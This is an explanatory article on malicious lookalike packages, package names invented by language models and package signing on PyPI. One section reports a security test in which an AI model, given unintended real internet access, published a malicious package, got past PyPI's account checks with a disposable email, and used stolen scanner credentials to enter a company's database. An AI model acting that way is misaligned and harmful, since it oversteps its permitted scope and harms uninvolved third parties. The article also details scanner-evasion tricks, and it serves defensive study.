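On 26 March 2024 the security company Phylum (2024) detected many packages with misspelt names on PyPI. They came in two bursts about 20 hours apart. Check Point, another security company, counted about 200 packages in the first burst and more than 500 in total, according to TechTarget.

Phylum's counts of the most imitated names include 29 variations of TensorFlow and 26 of PyTorch, together about a tenth of the wave (The Hacker News, 2024). `requirements`, a word Python developers often type when installing a project's dependencies, had 67. Mend.io describes more than 100 of the packages as aimed at machine learning libraries, but it counts Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, among those libraries. The attacker seems to have worked from a list of popular names that included some AI frameworks, rather than singling out AI developers.

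Whoever compiled the list was also careless. Phylum points out that PyTorch's package is called `torch`, not `pytorch`, so a misspelling of `pytorch` could catch only people who already thought the package was called `pytorch`.

The malware stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord tokens, and tried to install a script that would run whenever the computer started. It ran only on Windows, so it could have harmed a developer using a Windows laptop but not a Linux training cluster or build server.

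Check Point found that each package came from a different account, which suggests that the attacker had automated the whole process. PyPI could not stop this by banning accounts one at a time. It suspended all new registrations and new projects from 02:16 to 12:56 UTC on 28 March, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024). For those 10 hours and 40 minutes, legitimate newcomers could not publish either. PyPI had already suspended registrations three times in 2023, once for ten days.

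### The package that an AI model uploaded

One well-documented lookalike package of 2026 came from an AI model in a security test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment let it reach the real internet.

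Claude found setup instructions that told the company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name, expecting the company's systems to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and tried several ways of paying for a phone number to get one. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) adds that Claude eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, and published three versions of the package. Anthropic first blamed Claude's belief that everything was simulated. It now also calls the behaviour reckless, because Claude still attacked in repeat runs with clearer signs that the internet was real.

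Anthropic did not name the package in its first report. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, identifies it as `mlflow-ui` (Hakan, 2026). MLflow is a widely used tool for tracking machine learning experiments, and "ui" suggests a user interface for it. An account called `skydev-mirror-7719` created the project on 18 July.

Anthropic writes that the package was online for roughly an hour, but Hakan found in PyPI's public change log that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. The log is probably the more accurate source for how long people could install it from PyPI.

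In that short time the package ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner belonging to a security company that routinely installs new PyPI packages to check them for malware. The code stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get into the company's database. Installing a suspect package also runs its code, so a scanner that does this needs to be an isolated machine with no valuable credentials.

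### How to measure the closeness of two names

Automatic name checks usually start with edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. To find it, a program works through ever longer beginnings of the two names. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j of the other, then

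D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c,

where c is 0 if the i-th and j-th characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution.

The misspelling `tensourflow` has an edit distance of 1 from `tensorflow` because the names differ only by the `u` inserted after `tenso`.

*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection system that treats two names as close if their edit distance is at most 2. The table applies this limit to several names. The `facebook-llama` example comes from Hugging Face, where somebody used that account name to imitate Meta's `meta-llama`.

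| Known name | Other name | Edits | Distance | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tensorflow` | `tensourflow` | Insert one letter | 1 | Yes |
| `pytorch` | `pytoich` | Replace one letter | 1 | Yes |
| `torch` | `pytoich` | Insert two letters, replace one | 3 | No |
| `matplotlib` | `catplotlib` | Replace one letter | 1 | Yes |
| `mlflow` | `mlflow-ui` | Insert three characters | 3 | No |
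| `langchain-core` | `langchain-core-mcp` | Insert four characters | 4 | No |
| `meta-llama` | `facebook-llama` | Replace three letters, insert four | 7 | No |

Edit distance catches typing mistakes, but it can miss a name with a believable ending because the ending adds several characters at once. It can also miss related names that share almost no letters. Many developers would connect a Facebook account with a Meta account, for example, because Facebook is Meta's former name. A checker would also miss `pytoich` if its list of popular packages contained only the real name, `torch`. It would, however, flag `catplotlib`, which Jiang and colleagues give as an example of a deliberate play on words that should confuse nobody.

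A higher limit would catch more add-ons but would be useless for short names, because three edits to `torch` can leave only two of its five letters.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also compare names with an embedding model, which turns each name into a list of numbers so that related names get similar lists. They trained the model further on about 9.1 million package names. Their system flags pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.93, where 1 is the maximum.

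They tested these measures on 1,239 known attacks. Edit distance alone, at its best threshold, detected 80% of the pairs. An embedding model trained on ordinary text detected 85%, and their own model detected 90%. Their full search, which combines both kinds of measure, found 99%. But all of these attacks were already on record as cases of name confusion, so the test is weak evidence of how well the measures detect deceptive names that nobody has recognised. The embedding model is also less reliable for very short names. For example, it gives `xml` and `yml` a similarity of only 0.7.

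### What indexes and scanners catch

When PyPI compares a new package name with existing ones, it ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character. It also refuses a name that differs from an existing one only in easily confused characters, such as the letter l and the digit 1. This rule would reject `tensorf1ow` but not `tensourflow`. Jiang and colleagues report that PyPI and npm also use measures like edit distance to flag suspicious names.

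An index cannot simply ban every close name, because most are harmless. An earlier study had flagged 640,482 packages for their names without finding malware in them. Jiang and colleagues drew 626 of these at random and examined the 601 that were still available. They judged 464 (77%) harmless and suspected the other 137 of being attacks in preparation.

To reduce the false alarms, ConfuGuard checks information about each package, such as its description, maintainers and release history. It uses a language model to assess some of this, for example whether the package has a different purpose from the one it resembles. Jiang and colleagues report that false alarms fell from 77% to 13%. The 13% is 72 false alarms among 543 packages, but some of those packages were suspected attacks. Among the 463 harmless packages alone, the rate was about 16%. ConfuGuard also detected 386 (87%) of the 443 known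 malicious packages for which enough information survived.

The system did much worse in real use. After three months, analysts at Socket, a security company with a co-author on the study, had labelled 1,561 flagged packages and classed 1,260 (81%) as false alarms. Jiang and colleagues explain that many of these were possible attacks in preparation that the analysts could not confirm. When the researchers ran the system again on these labelled packages, it still flagged 532 of the 1,023 harmless ones it could assess.

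They call the remaining 301 packages confirmed attacks, but only 63 contained malware. Another 230 had suspicious names but no malicious code yet. About one alert in 25 therefore led to malware, and 37,266 more packages were waiting for review. One customer also complained that a false alarm about its package had damaged its reputation.

Attackers can adapt to such checks. One ConfuGuard rule counts more than five versions as a sign that a package is actively maintained. The Hacker News' *TrapDoor Supply Chain Attack Spreads Credential-Stealing Malware via npm, PyPI, and CratesIO* (2026) reports a May 2026 campaign, aimed partly at AI developers, with more than 384 versions across about 34 packages, or about 11 each. Another rule counts it as a sign that two names are unrelated if their lengths differ by more than 30%, which would have counted in favour of `mlflow-ui`. Each rule contributes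 only part of the final score, so neither would necessarily have cleared these packages.

Checking a package only when it first appears can miss malware added later. Jiang and colleagues studied 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names and estimated that 32 of them (13%) received their malware at least five days after the first release. The attackers may have been waiting for the packages to gain users.

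The malware in `mailreader` evaded scanners that run the code. The pickle file was in `mailreader`, but the code that opened it was in a second package, `confext`, published from another account. Neither package looked malicious alone. The attacker had also encrypted the payload with the name of a module that Python loads along with `requests`, a popular library for web requests. In a project that had already loaded `requests`, the malware found this name and used it to decrypt the payload. When a scanner imported `mailreader` by itself, the payload stayed encrypted and the package ran as a working mail parser.

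PyPI can quarantine a suspicious package, which blocks installation but keeps the project for examination. It quarantined `mlflow-ui` automatically within minutes, whereas the malicious LiteLLM versions from the first attack, in March 2026, stayed available for two and a half hours. A new project with hardly any users is easier to block because a mistaken quarantine would inconvenience almost nobody, while mistakenly blocking LiteLLM could break thousands of builds.

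### Why downloads are not victims

PyPI's download figures count requests for files. Mirrors copy new releases automatically, and security companies fetch them for scanning, so even a package that no developer wants will soon have some downloads. Repeat downloads by build servers add to the count.

Automated installs can distort the download count of a small package such as `mlflow-ui`. Hakan found 19 downloads on 18 July, counting only those made with pip, which leaves out mirroring tools. That total is close to the 15 systems on which Anthropic says the code ran. But at least one of those systems was a scanner, and Anthropic mentions that automated scanners were installing the package while the test was still going on, so perhaps no developer ever installed it by mistake.

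On the same day, the real `mlflow` had 778,243 downloads, about 41,000 times as many as the fake. Hakan calculates that if 1% of these downloads had gone to the lookalike, the attacker could have collected up to 7,800 sets of credentials. Nothing in the case suggests that so many people would have chosen the wrong name.

Attackers can also inflate a package's download count, which makes the package look trustworthy to people and sometimes to scanners. ConfuGuard treats PyPI packages with more than 5,000 downloads a week as popular and compares them only with packages at least ten times as popular.

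### Which cases become public

Published cases are a small and unrepresentative part of the total. Aguirre (2026), in *Open Source Supply Chain Threats*, counted 1,228 malicious packages in December 2025, 136 on PyPI and the rest on npm. Few such packages get their own article. The companies that write about them sell security products and have reason to choose cases that attract readers, such as those involving famous names or AI. An increase in articles about fake AI packages could therefore reflect more attacks or more interest in the subject.

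Scanners also mainly find the kinds of attack they were designed to detect. The campaign that included `mailreader` began on 25 September, and The Hacker News reported it on 3 December. When an index deletes a malicious package, researchers often lose the information they need to study it. Jiang and colleagues still had that information for only 443 of their 1,239 known attacks.

The public might never have heard of `mlflow-ui` if Anthropic had not searched its own records. Even after the announcement, outsiders at first suspected `anthropickit`, a separate malicious package that had attracted little attention until people went looking for Claude's. Corgea (2026) considered it a strong candidate because it stole SSH keys and other secrets during installation and had appeared at about the right time.

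## Experiments on package names that language models invent

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the name of one of these packages on PyPI and wait for the model to recommend it again. The attacker can collect such names in advance by prompting the model, whereas someone who publishes an ordinary lookalike package has to guess which mistakes people will make.

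Researchers call the mistake a package hallucination and the attack slopsquatting. According to *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the term "slopsquatting" came from a conversation between Nesbitt and Larson in April 2025 about package indexes' logs of failed lookups. These logs could show which missing packages people were trying to install, and therefore which invented names would be most useful to an attacker.

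The experiments measure both how often models invent package names and how often they repeat them. Repetition matters because an invented name is useful to an attacker only if other users will see it too. A name that a model gives to everyone who asks a similar question can bring in new victims for months.

### The first experiments

In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado put 457 programming questions to GPT-3.5, which recommended at least one nonexistent package for almost 30% of them. In a larger test, reported in March 2024 in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, he put 47,803 "how to" questions about five programming languages to four models and told them to admit when they didn't know the answer. The share of answers with an invented package ranged from 22.2% for GPT-3.5 to 64.5% for Gemini Pro. He then chose 20 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each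 model every question 100 times. The repetition rate for invented names ranged from 13.6% to 24.2% across the models.

One of the repeated names was `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face has a command-line tool with that name, but it comes in a package named `huggingface_hub`, and no one had registered `huggingface-cli` on PyPI. Lanyado registered it in December 2023 with an empty package. He also uploaded a package with a nonsense name, `blabladsa123`, to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. After three months he counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads of `huggingface-cli`. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that by February the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included the fake package.

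An attacker could clearly have reached many machines this way, but it is less clear how many of the downloads resulted from a model's advice. A person who knew the tool could easily have guessed the same package name, and anyone who followed Alibaba's instructions need not have used a model. The nonsense package's download count also doesn't measure how often build servers downloaded `huggingface-cli` repeatedly.

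The first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands and asked each model which packages the task required. They then checked these names against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

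Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist. These invented packages had 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for the three commercial models (all versions of GPT) and 21.7% for the 13 open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Spracklen and colleagues found a rate of 4.05% for GPT-4, about a sixth of Lanyado's 24.2%. Part of the difference probably arises because Lanyado counted answers with at least one invented package, while Spracklen and colleagues counted individual recommendations. If an answer recommends four real packages and one invented one, Lanyado's method counts the whole answer as bad, while the other method counts one bad recommendation out of five.

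Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore find the useful names by repeating the prompt a few times. However, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, so most fake packages would reach only one model's users.

Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package name, and almost half were at least six edits away, so a check for lookalike names would miss most of them. Real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for Python made up 8.7% of the invented names.

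### Whether the rates have fallen

The rate of invented package names has fallen sharply for the best open models but hardly at all for commercial ones. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of named packages that did not exist ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, far below the 2024 average for open models.

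The comparison with 2024 is not exact because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models to list the packages they needed. A correct import can use a different name from the package that provides it, and his first versions wrongly counted many of these as inventions. Correcting this and checking names against the live indexes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For commercial models, the choice of method therefore affects the measured rate at least as much as two years of development. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

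Small open models, which people can run on their own computers, still invent package names about as often as those of 2024 did. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages that eight such models recommended did not exist.

Prompts can affect how often packages are invented more than the choice of model does. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found almost no invented packages when six models worked on 189 realistic Python tasks. To get enough examples, the researchers added 100 harder prompts, including some for code that used a nonexistent library.

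Models respond badly to requests that name a nonexistent package. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 prompts and found that the models were about seven times as likely to write code for a correctly spelt fictional package as for a misspelt real one. Replacing the worst model with the best removed most answers that violated established theory, but almost none of the errors useful for slopsquatting. The user supplies the false name in these cases, so the study mainly measures whether a model objects to it.

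### How many users one fake name could reach

Suppose an attacker asks a model one programming question, once, and registers any invented name in the answer. The expected number of users who install the fake package is

N × h × r × s,

with the following values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Users who later ask the same model the same question | 1,000 | Assumption |
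| h | Chance that the attacker's answer contains an invented name | 0.03 | Churilov found 2.2–3.4% of answers, depending on the model |
| r | Chance that a user's answer repeats that name | 0.52 | Spracklen and colleagues found that 43% always recurred and 39% never did; assumes that the other 18% recur half the time |
| s | Share of users who install it without checking | 0.1 | Assumption |

On average, about 16 users would see the fake name (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.52), and one or two would install it.

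A real attacker would do much better by testing questions first. With these figures, about 1.3% of questions (0.03 × 0.43) produce an invented name that recurs every time, so the attacker would need to try about 78 questions to find one. If 1,000 users then asked that question, nearly all of them would see the name and about 100 would install the package. Nobody would install it if the name never recurred. Churilov spent about $1,160 on roughly 200,000 answers, so at that rate the search would cost less than a dollar.

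The weakest assumption is that 1,000 people ask exactly the same question, since changing the wording may change the answer. The repetition figures also come from older models. Churilov's data allow a rough check that doesn't depend on repeated questions. All five of his models invented 104 of the same names, which appeared 2,699 times in total, or about 26 times each. An average name therefore appeared about 130 times per million answers. If one appearance in ten leads to an installation, that is 13 installations per million answers. The number of victims would therefore depend mainly on how many coding questions people ask.

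The attacker must also be able to register the name. PyPI bans some names and treats others as equivalent to existing ones. When Churilov sent an earlier list of more than 100 Python names to PyPI's security team, the team said outsiders could register only 41 of them.

### Agents that check the index first

Coding agents can reduce the number of invented names by searching the web or running commands to look up a package before recommending or installing it. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, Sean Park selected the ten tasks on which plain models had invented the most packages and ran them by hand in three coding tools. Claude Code and Codex CLI invented roughly half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, with added tools for searching the web and reading documentation, invented even fewer, but still invented some. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable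 rate, and none of the added tools was a dedicated PyPI lookup.

Giving the model information about real packages also helps, and cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5% in the test of eight small models. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on answers without invented packages, which lowered its rate from 16.1% to 2.7%. However, the share of coding problems it solved in a standard test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

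Checking only whether a package exists does not stop the attack, because the check succeeds once the attacker has registered the invented name. Before then, pip would report an error anyway. The check can still prompt the agent to choose a real package and keep the invented name out of documentation that other people might copy.

Many invented names are already taken. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small local models existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. In *Slopsquatting* (2026), Schipper checked four names that a recent study had given as examples of invented names and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which formats text tables and has had no release since 2012. A model may recommend it for extracting tables from PDF files, but the package that does this is `tabula-py`. `tabula` is harmless, but an existence check would also accept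 a malicious package under the same name.

Agents do not reliably check packages before installing them. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) asked agents to set up projects whose documentation contained wrong package names or untrusted indexes. It tested seven models in four harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands. None of the harnesses automatically looked up names on PyPI. The agents corrected obvious misspellings in almost every run, but some installed plausible variants such as `azurecore` instead of `azure-core`. They nearly always accepted an untrusted index. Results depended on the combination of model and harness, so a better model alone did not solve the problem.

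Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program that checks each install command before it runs and blocks misspelt and nonexistent names, untrusted indexes and versions with known vulnerabilities. According to *YUL* (2026), it catches 10 of their 11 attack scenarios, but those scenarios used names close to real ones. The program would be less likely to catch an invented name that resembles no known package and that an attacker has already registered.

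A better check would cover who published the package, how old it is and whether anyone uses it. A cooldown, which makes the installer ignore very recent releases, would also block a newly registered name for a while.

Coding agents can install packages soon after they are registered. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who examined 8,265 files that websites publish to guide language models and found names of unregistered packages or domains in 120 of them. They registered harmless packages under a few of these names, and the packages reported back when they ran. The first report from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Coding agents, including Claude and Codex, had started some of the installations. It is unknown whether a model had invented the names in the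 files.

### From invented names to real attacks

An invented name can spread even if no model ever repeats it. In October 2025 somebody added 47 AI-written skill files, which contain instructions for coding agents, to a public GitHub repository. At least two of them included a command to run `react-codeshift`, an npm package that did not exist. The name seems to combine those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. People copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories, according to *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of the security company Aikido. Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers from using it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from scanners and mirrors, and then one to four a day. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions, although people could have run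 the same command.

Language models also invent names for other things that agents download. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found invented names in up to 85% of requests to copy a GitHub repository and up to 100% of requests to install a skill.

Someone has published malware under at least one package name that models had invented, but there is no well-documented case of a victim installing such a package on a model's advice. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months after his tests and found that 25 (1.1%) had since been registered. One of these, on npm, had contained malware. Churilov had accidentally published his list of the 104 names that all five models invented. Only one of them was registered, about the same proportion as among the unpublished names, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect from publication.

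The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that PyPI or npm had previously removed for malware. The models may have learned these names from the packages instead of inventing them.

*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) is harder to assess because its account is second-hand. It describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a malicious package with an invented name. The engineer noticed that the package's repository was only a few days old and did not install it. The title also applies the 19.7% rate from the 2024 study to AI in general, although most of the models in that study were open models, which invented package names much more often than today's best models do.

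In a podcast on malicious packages, OpenSourceMalware cites Events Channel, an npm package with 168,000 downloads, as an example of an attacker using a name invented by a language model. Park makes the same claim about `ccxt-mexc-futures`, a malicious package on PyPI. Confirming either claim would require evidence that a model produced the name before the attacker registered it. A package recorded as malware is also not always part of a criminal attack. OpenSourceMalware reports that researchers seeking rewards accounted for 25 to 41% of the malicious packages added to the OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025.

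## How many machine learning projects sign, and who checks

A fake package with an invented name would be easier to expose if genuine projects signed their releases and installers checked the publisher, but neither practice is common yet. In 2025, about one in six new files on PyPI had an attestation, and in October 2026, neither pip nor uv reliably checked signatures before installing a package.

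### Adoption on PyPI

When PyPI launched attestations in November 2024, more than 19,000 projects had registered a trusted publisher, according to Trail of Bits. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing by the end of 2025. Trusted publishers uploaded more than 20% of that year's files, and 17% of uploads included an attestation, or roughly 660,000 of over 3.9 million new files.

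At least one in seven trusted uploads therefore had no attestation. Some projects probably still use a version of the publishing action older than 1.11.0, which provides the short-lived credential but not the signature.

Trusted publishing has also grown faster than PyPI as a whole. PyPI received 241,000 new files in February 2024 and 377,000 in October 2025, and the share from trusted publishers rose over the same period (PyPI, 2025).

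Counting projects instead of files gives a much lower figure. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) looked up the latest release of each package on PyPI, npm, crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby), and found an attestation or a similar record for only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages, depending on the index. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 study that found signatures for about 4% of PyPI projects. The share of projects that sign may therefore have changed little in ten years, although only about half of the PGP signatures that Schorlemmer and colleagues checked on PyPI were sound.

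Santos-Grueiro found that 40% of the PyPI packages in three samples had an attestation for at least one release. But the samples included only packages with four or more releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and one over-represented projects that publish often and automatically. When Santos-Grueiro drew packages at random from five indexes, only 13.7% had enough releases to qualify.

### Projects, uploads and downloads

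These figures don't contradict each other, because they have different denominators. Suppose an invented index has 1,000 projects, most of them abandoned:

| Group | Projects | Files uploaded this year | Downloads this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned, unsigned | 800 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Active, unsigned | 150 | 8,000 | 600,000 |
| Active, signed | 50 | 2,000 | 300,000 |
| Share signed | 5% | 20% | 30% |

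The abandoned projects lower the share of projects that sign but don't affect the share of uploads. If one unsigned project with 400,000 downloads started signing, the project share would rise from 5% to 5.1%, while the download share would rise from 30% to 70%. The number of files in a release also affects the share of uploads. PyTorch 2.15.0 counts as 28 uploads, while a small library often uploads one wheel and one source distribution.

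The download share comes closest to what people install, though build servers distort it by downloading the same file repeatedly. A rough substitute is Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, which lists the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI and marks those whose latest release has attestations. At launch in November 2024, 20 of the 360 did, according to the forum thread *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. The tracker counts every package equally, so it does not measure the share of downloads. It does separate projects that could sign but don't from those that have had no release since attestations became available.

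### Machine learning packages

These figures cover all kinds of software, so the evidence for machine learning has to come from individual packages. The table includes ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks; JAX, Google's library for numerical computing; Transformers, Hugging Face's library of models; and vLLM, which runs language models on servers.

| Package | How the project publishes | Attestations |
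|---|---|---|
| `torch` | With twine, without trusted publishing | None for any of the 28 wheels of version 2.15.0 (October 2026) |
| `onnx` | Through its own pipeline | Yes; ONNX explains how to check version 1.20.1 |
| `ultralytics` | Trusted publishing, adopted before December 2024 | Yes, before the 2024 attack; current status not established |
| `litellm` | Trusted publishing since March 2026 | None before the March 2026 attack; missing from many releases soon afterwards |
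| `aiohttp`, a web library that LiteLLM uses | From workflows that run on release tags | Yes, according to Santos-Grueiro |
| `tensorflow` | With a stored token for ARM wheels in 2023; current method not established | Not established |
| `agent-framework` | Not established | Not established |
| `jax`, `transformers`, `vllm`, NVIDIA's packages | Not established | Not established |

A package marked "Not established" may still be signed. Anyone can look up a release in the security tab that PyPI added to its project pages in November 2026.

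PyTorch would have to change its release process to publish attestations, because its scripts copy finished wheels to PyPI from its own index. If it moved the copying into a registered workflow, each wheel could have a publish attestation, but this would show only which workflow uploaded the file. To show where the wheel was compiled, the build workflow would also have to produce SLSA provenance, and the scripts would have to copy it to PyPI with the wheel.

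LiteLLM adopted attestations after the March attack but did not use them consistently. Santos-Grueiro counted 56 legitimate LiteLLM releases published within 90 days of the attack that lacked an attestation although an earlier release had one. A rule that rejects unsigned releases from projects that have signed before would have blocked all 56. Users can infer very little from a missing signature when a project signs so irregularly.

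Such lapses are less common elsewhere. Of 188 packages on several indexes that had published a stable release with provenance or an attestation, 19 (10.1%) later published one with neither.

### Files from other sources

An attestation covers one exact file, so one for a wheel on PyPI cannot be used to verify a different build of the same library on another server. It is unclear whether PyTorch's own index provides signatures for any of its builds, though a separate index can in principle. Pulp, a program for running package mirrors, can copy attestations from PyPI along with the packages and provide them to users who want to check them.

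Conda, an installer popular in scientific computing, gets its packages from separate collections called channels. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) found no signatures for conda to verify. Conda could detect altered files by their hashes, but only with a lock file and some extra steps.

Container images can be signed separately from the packages inside them. LiteLLM signs its images, but it is not established whether PyTorch and NVIDIA currently sign theirs. A valid signature shows that an image has not changed since somebody signed it, but the packages inside may not have been genuine when the publisher installed them.

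### What makes projects sign

Schorlemmer and colleagues provide a baseline from before PyPI had attestations. They measured how often developers signed in four registries and how many of the signatures were sound:

| Registry | What developers signed | Policy or tools | Sound signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Packages | Signature required | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Packages, with PGP | Signing played down | 50.2% |
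| Hugging Face | Changes to model repositories | No policy | 20.2% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | Dedicated signing tool | 100% |

The last column covers only files or changes that had a signature, so the Docker Hub figure doesn't mean that every image there was signed. Unsound signatures included those with expired or revoked keys. Hugging Face's figure is the lowest, and even a sound signature there covered only one change to a model's repository. Signed and unsigned changes could alternate, so the model as a whole had no guarantee.

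Schorlemmer and colleagues then compared the registries over time to find out why developers sign. Nearly all packages on Maven Central had signatures because the registry required them. Signing on PyPI fell when the registry stopped encouraging it. Good tools improved the quality of signatures, and developers who had signed a package once tended to continue. Well-known attacks and new security standards had no visible effect on signing.

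This comparison assumes that developers behave similarly in all four registries, so it is not a controlled experiment. A company that publishes Java libraries may have different reasons to sign than a student who uploads a model. LiteLLM also shows that an attack can lead the affected project to start signing, even if few others do the same.

PyPI rejects invalid attestations, which largely solves the quality problem. Getting more projects to use attestations is harder. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles were complicated implementation and unclear communication. The study covers only people who had tried to use SLSA or asked about it, so it misses developers who have never heard of it.

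Automation lets one person do this work for many projects. In *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, Willison gives the example of a project template that put hundreds of packages on trusted publishing.

### What installers check

Ryan tested 25 package managers against a simulated index that an attacker had taken over. The index added malicious code to genuine, popular packages, but the attacker did not have anyone's private signing keys. An attack counted as successful if the sample program ran the malicious code. Ryan ran each installer's default commands with and without a lock file.

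| Installer | Checks signatures | Checks hashes |
|---|---|---|
| pip | Missing or incomplete | With a lock file and extra steps |
| uv and Poetry | Missing or incomplete | With a lock file |
| conda | No signatures to check | With a lock file and extra steps |
| npm | After configuration | With a lock file |
| Go | By default | By default |

Only Go checked signatures by default. Nesbitt found that pip's own wheel for version 26.2.2 has a publish attestation, but pip does not require one from the packages it installs.

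pip's users rely on PyPI's own check at upload, which works only as long as the attacker is outside PyPI. Ryan expects attackers to turn to the indexes themselves if developers' accounts become harder to steal.

Python users can already protect themselves with hashes. Schütze (2026), in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*, recommends lock files with a hash for every file, and uv creates these automatically. Pinning only the version number is weaker, because PyPI accepts additional files for a release until 14 days after it is published. A hash would stop even a compromised PyPI from replacing a file the user had already locked.

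Users who want to check attestations need separate tools. The program `pypi-attestations` verifies individual files. Google's package information site, deps.dev, displays PyPI attestations, as Martin-Jones announced in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

PyPI's new security tab is the easiest way to check attestations. It shows whether all, some or none of a release's files have them, and it warns about a change or loss of provenance. PyPI (2026) explains that many warnings have innocent causes and that a release without provenance is not necessarily malicious. The tab came out of joint work on making attestations easier to understand, according to *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) by OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. However, the tab helps only people who open the page, so its warnings won't stop a build server from installing a release seconds after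 its upload.

JavaScript developers can have pnpm act on the same kind of change automatically, although it relies on the index's records and does not fully verify the signatures. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's rule against weaker evidence. Of these, 37.1% exempted some releases, most often a single security fix, `semver` 6.3.1. Even developers who choose strict checks must therefore spend time deciding which failures to ignore.

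### How a user learns whom to expect

A signature check is useful only if the user knows who should have signed. ONNX gives this information in its documentation. The user runs `pypi-attestations` with the downloaded file's name and the address of ONNX's GitHub repository, and the program confirms that the publisher matches `onnx/onnx`. That is manageable for one package, but few people would look up the right repository for every dependency of a large application.

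Python's standard lock file, `pylock.toml`, can record each file's publisher next to its hash. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* gives the example of `packaging` 26.0, whose attestation names the GitHub repository `pypa/packaging`. If the next version had a different publisher, an installer could stop and prompt the user.

Neither pip nor uv yet compares the publisher recorded in a pylock.toml file with the actual one, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. pip 26.1 did add experimental support for installing from these files (InfoQ, 2026), and Trail of Bits is working on a way to add publisher checks to pip through plugins. Until that is ready, the handbook suggests that developers review changes to their lock files for a publisher that has changed or disappeared. This can catch a hijacked account that publishes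 from a new repository, but it does not help with a first installation.

The forum discussion *Ideas for client side package provenance checks* considers letting users name the publisher in the install command. A request for `azure-cli from microsoft` would work, but `azure-enhanced-cli from microsoft` would fail if somebody else owned the package. This would protect first-time users from some lookalike packages. But account names are specific to one index, so "microsoft" on PyPI and on another index could be different publishers. The discussion also suggests using domain names, which mean the same everywhere, but indexes would have to check who owns them.

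### Whether PyPI should require signatures

*PEP 740* leaves open whether attestations should be mandatory. The best argument for requiring them is that an attacker with only a stolen publishing token could no longer upload anything. PyPI could enforce the rule without waiting for pip or uv to change.

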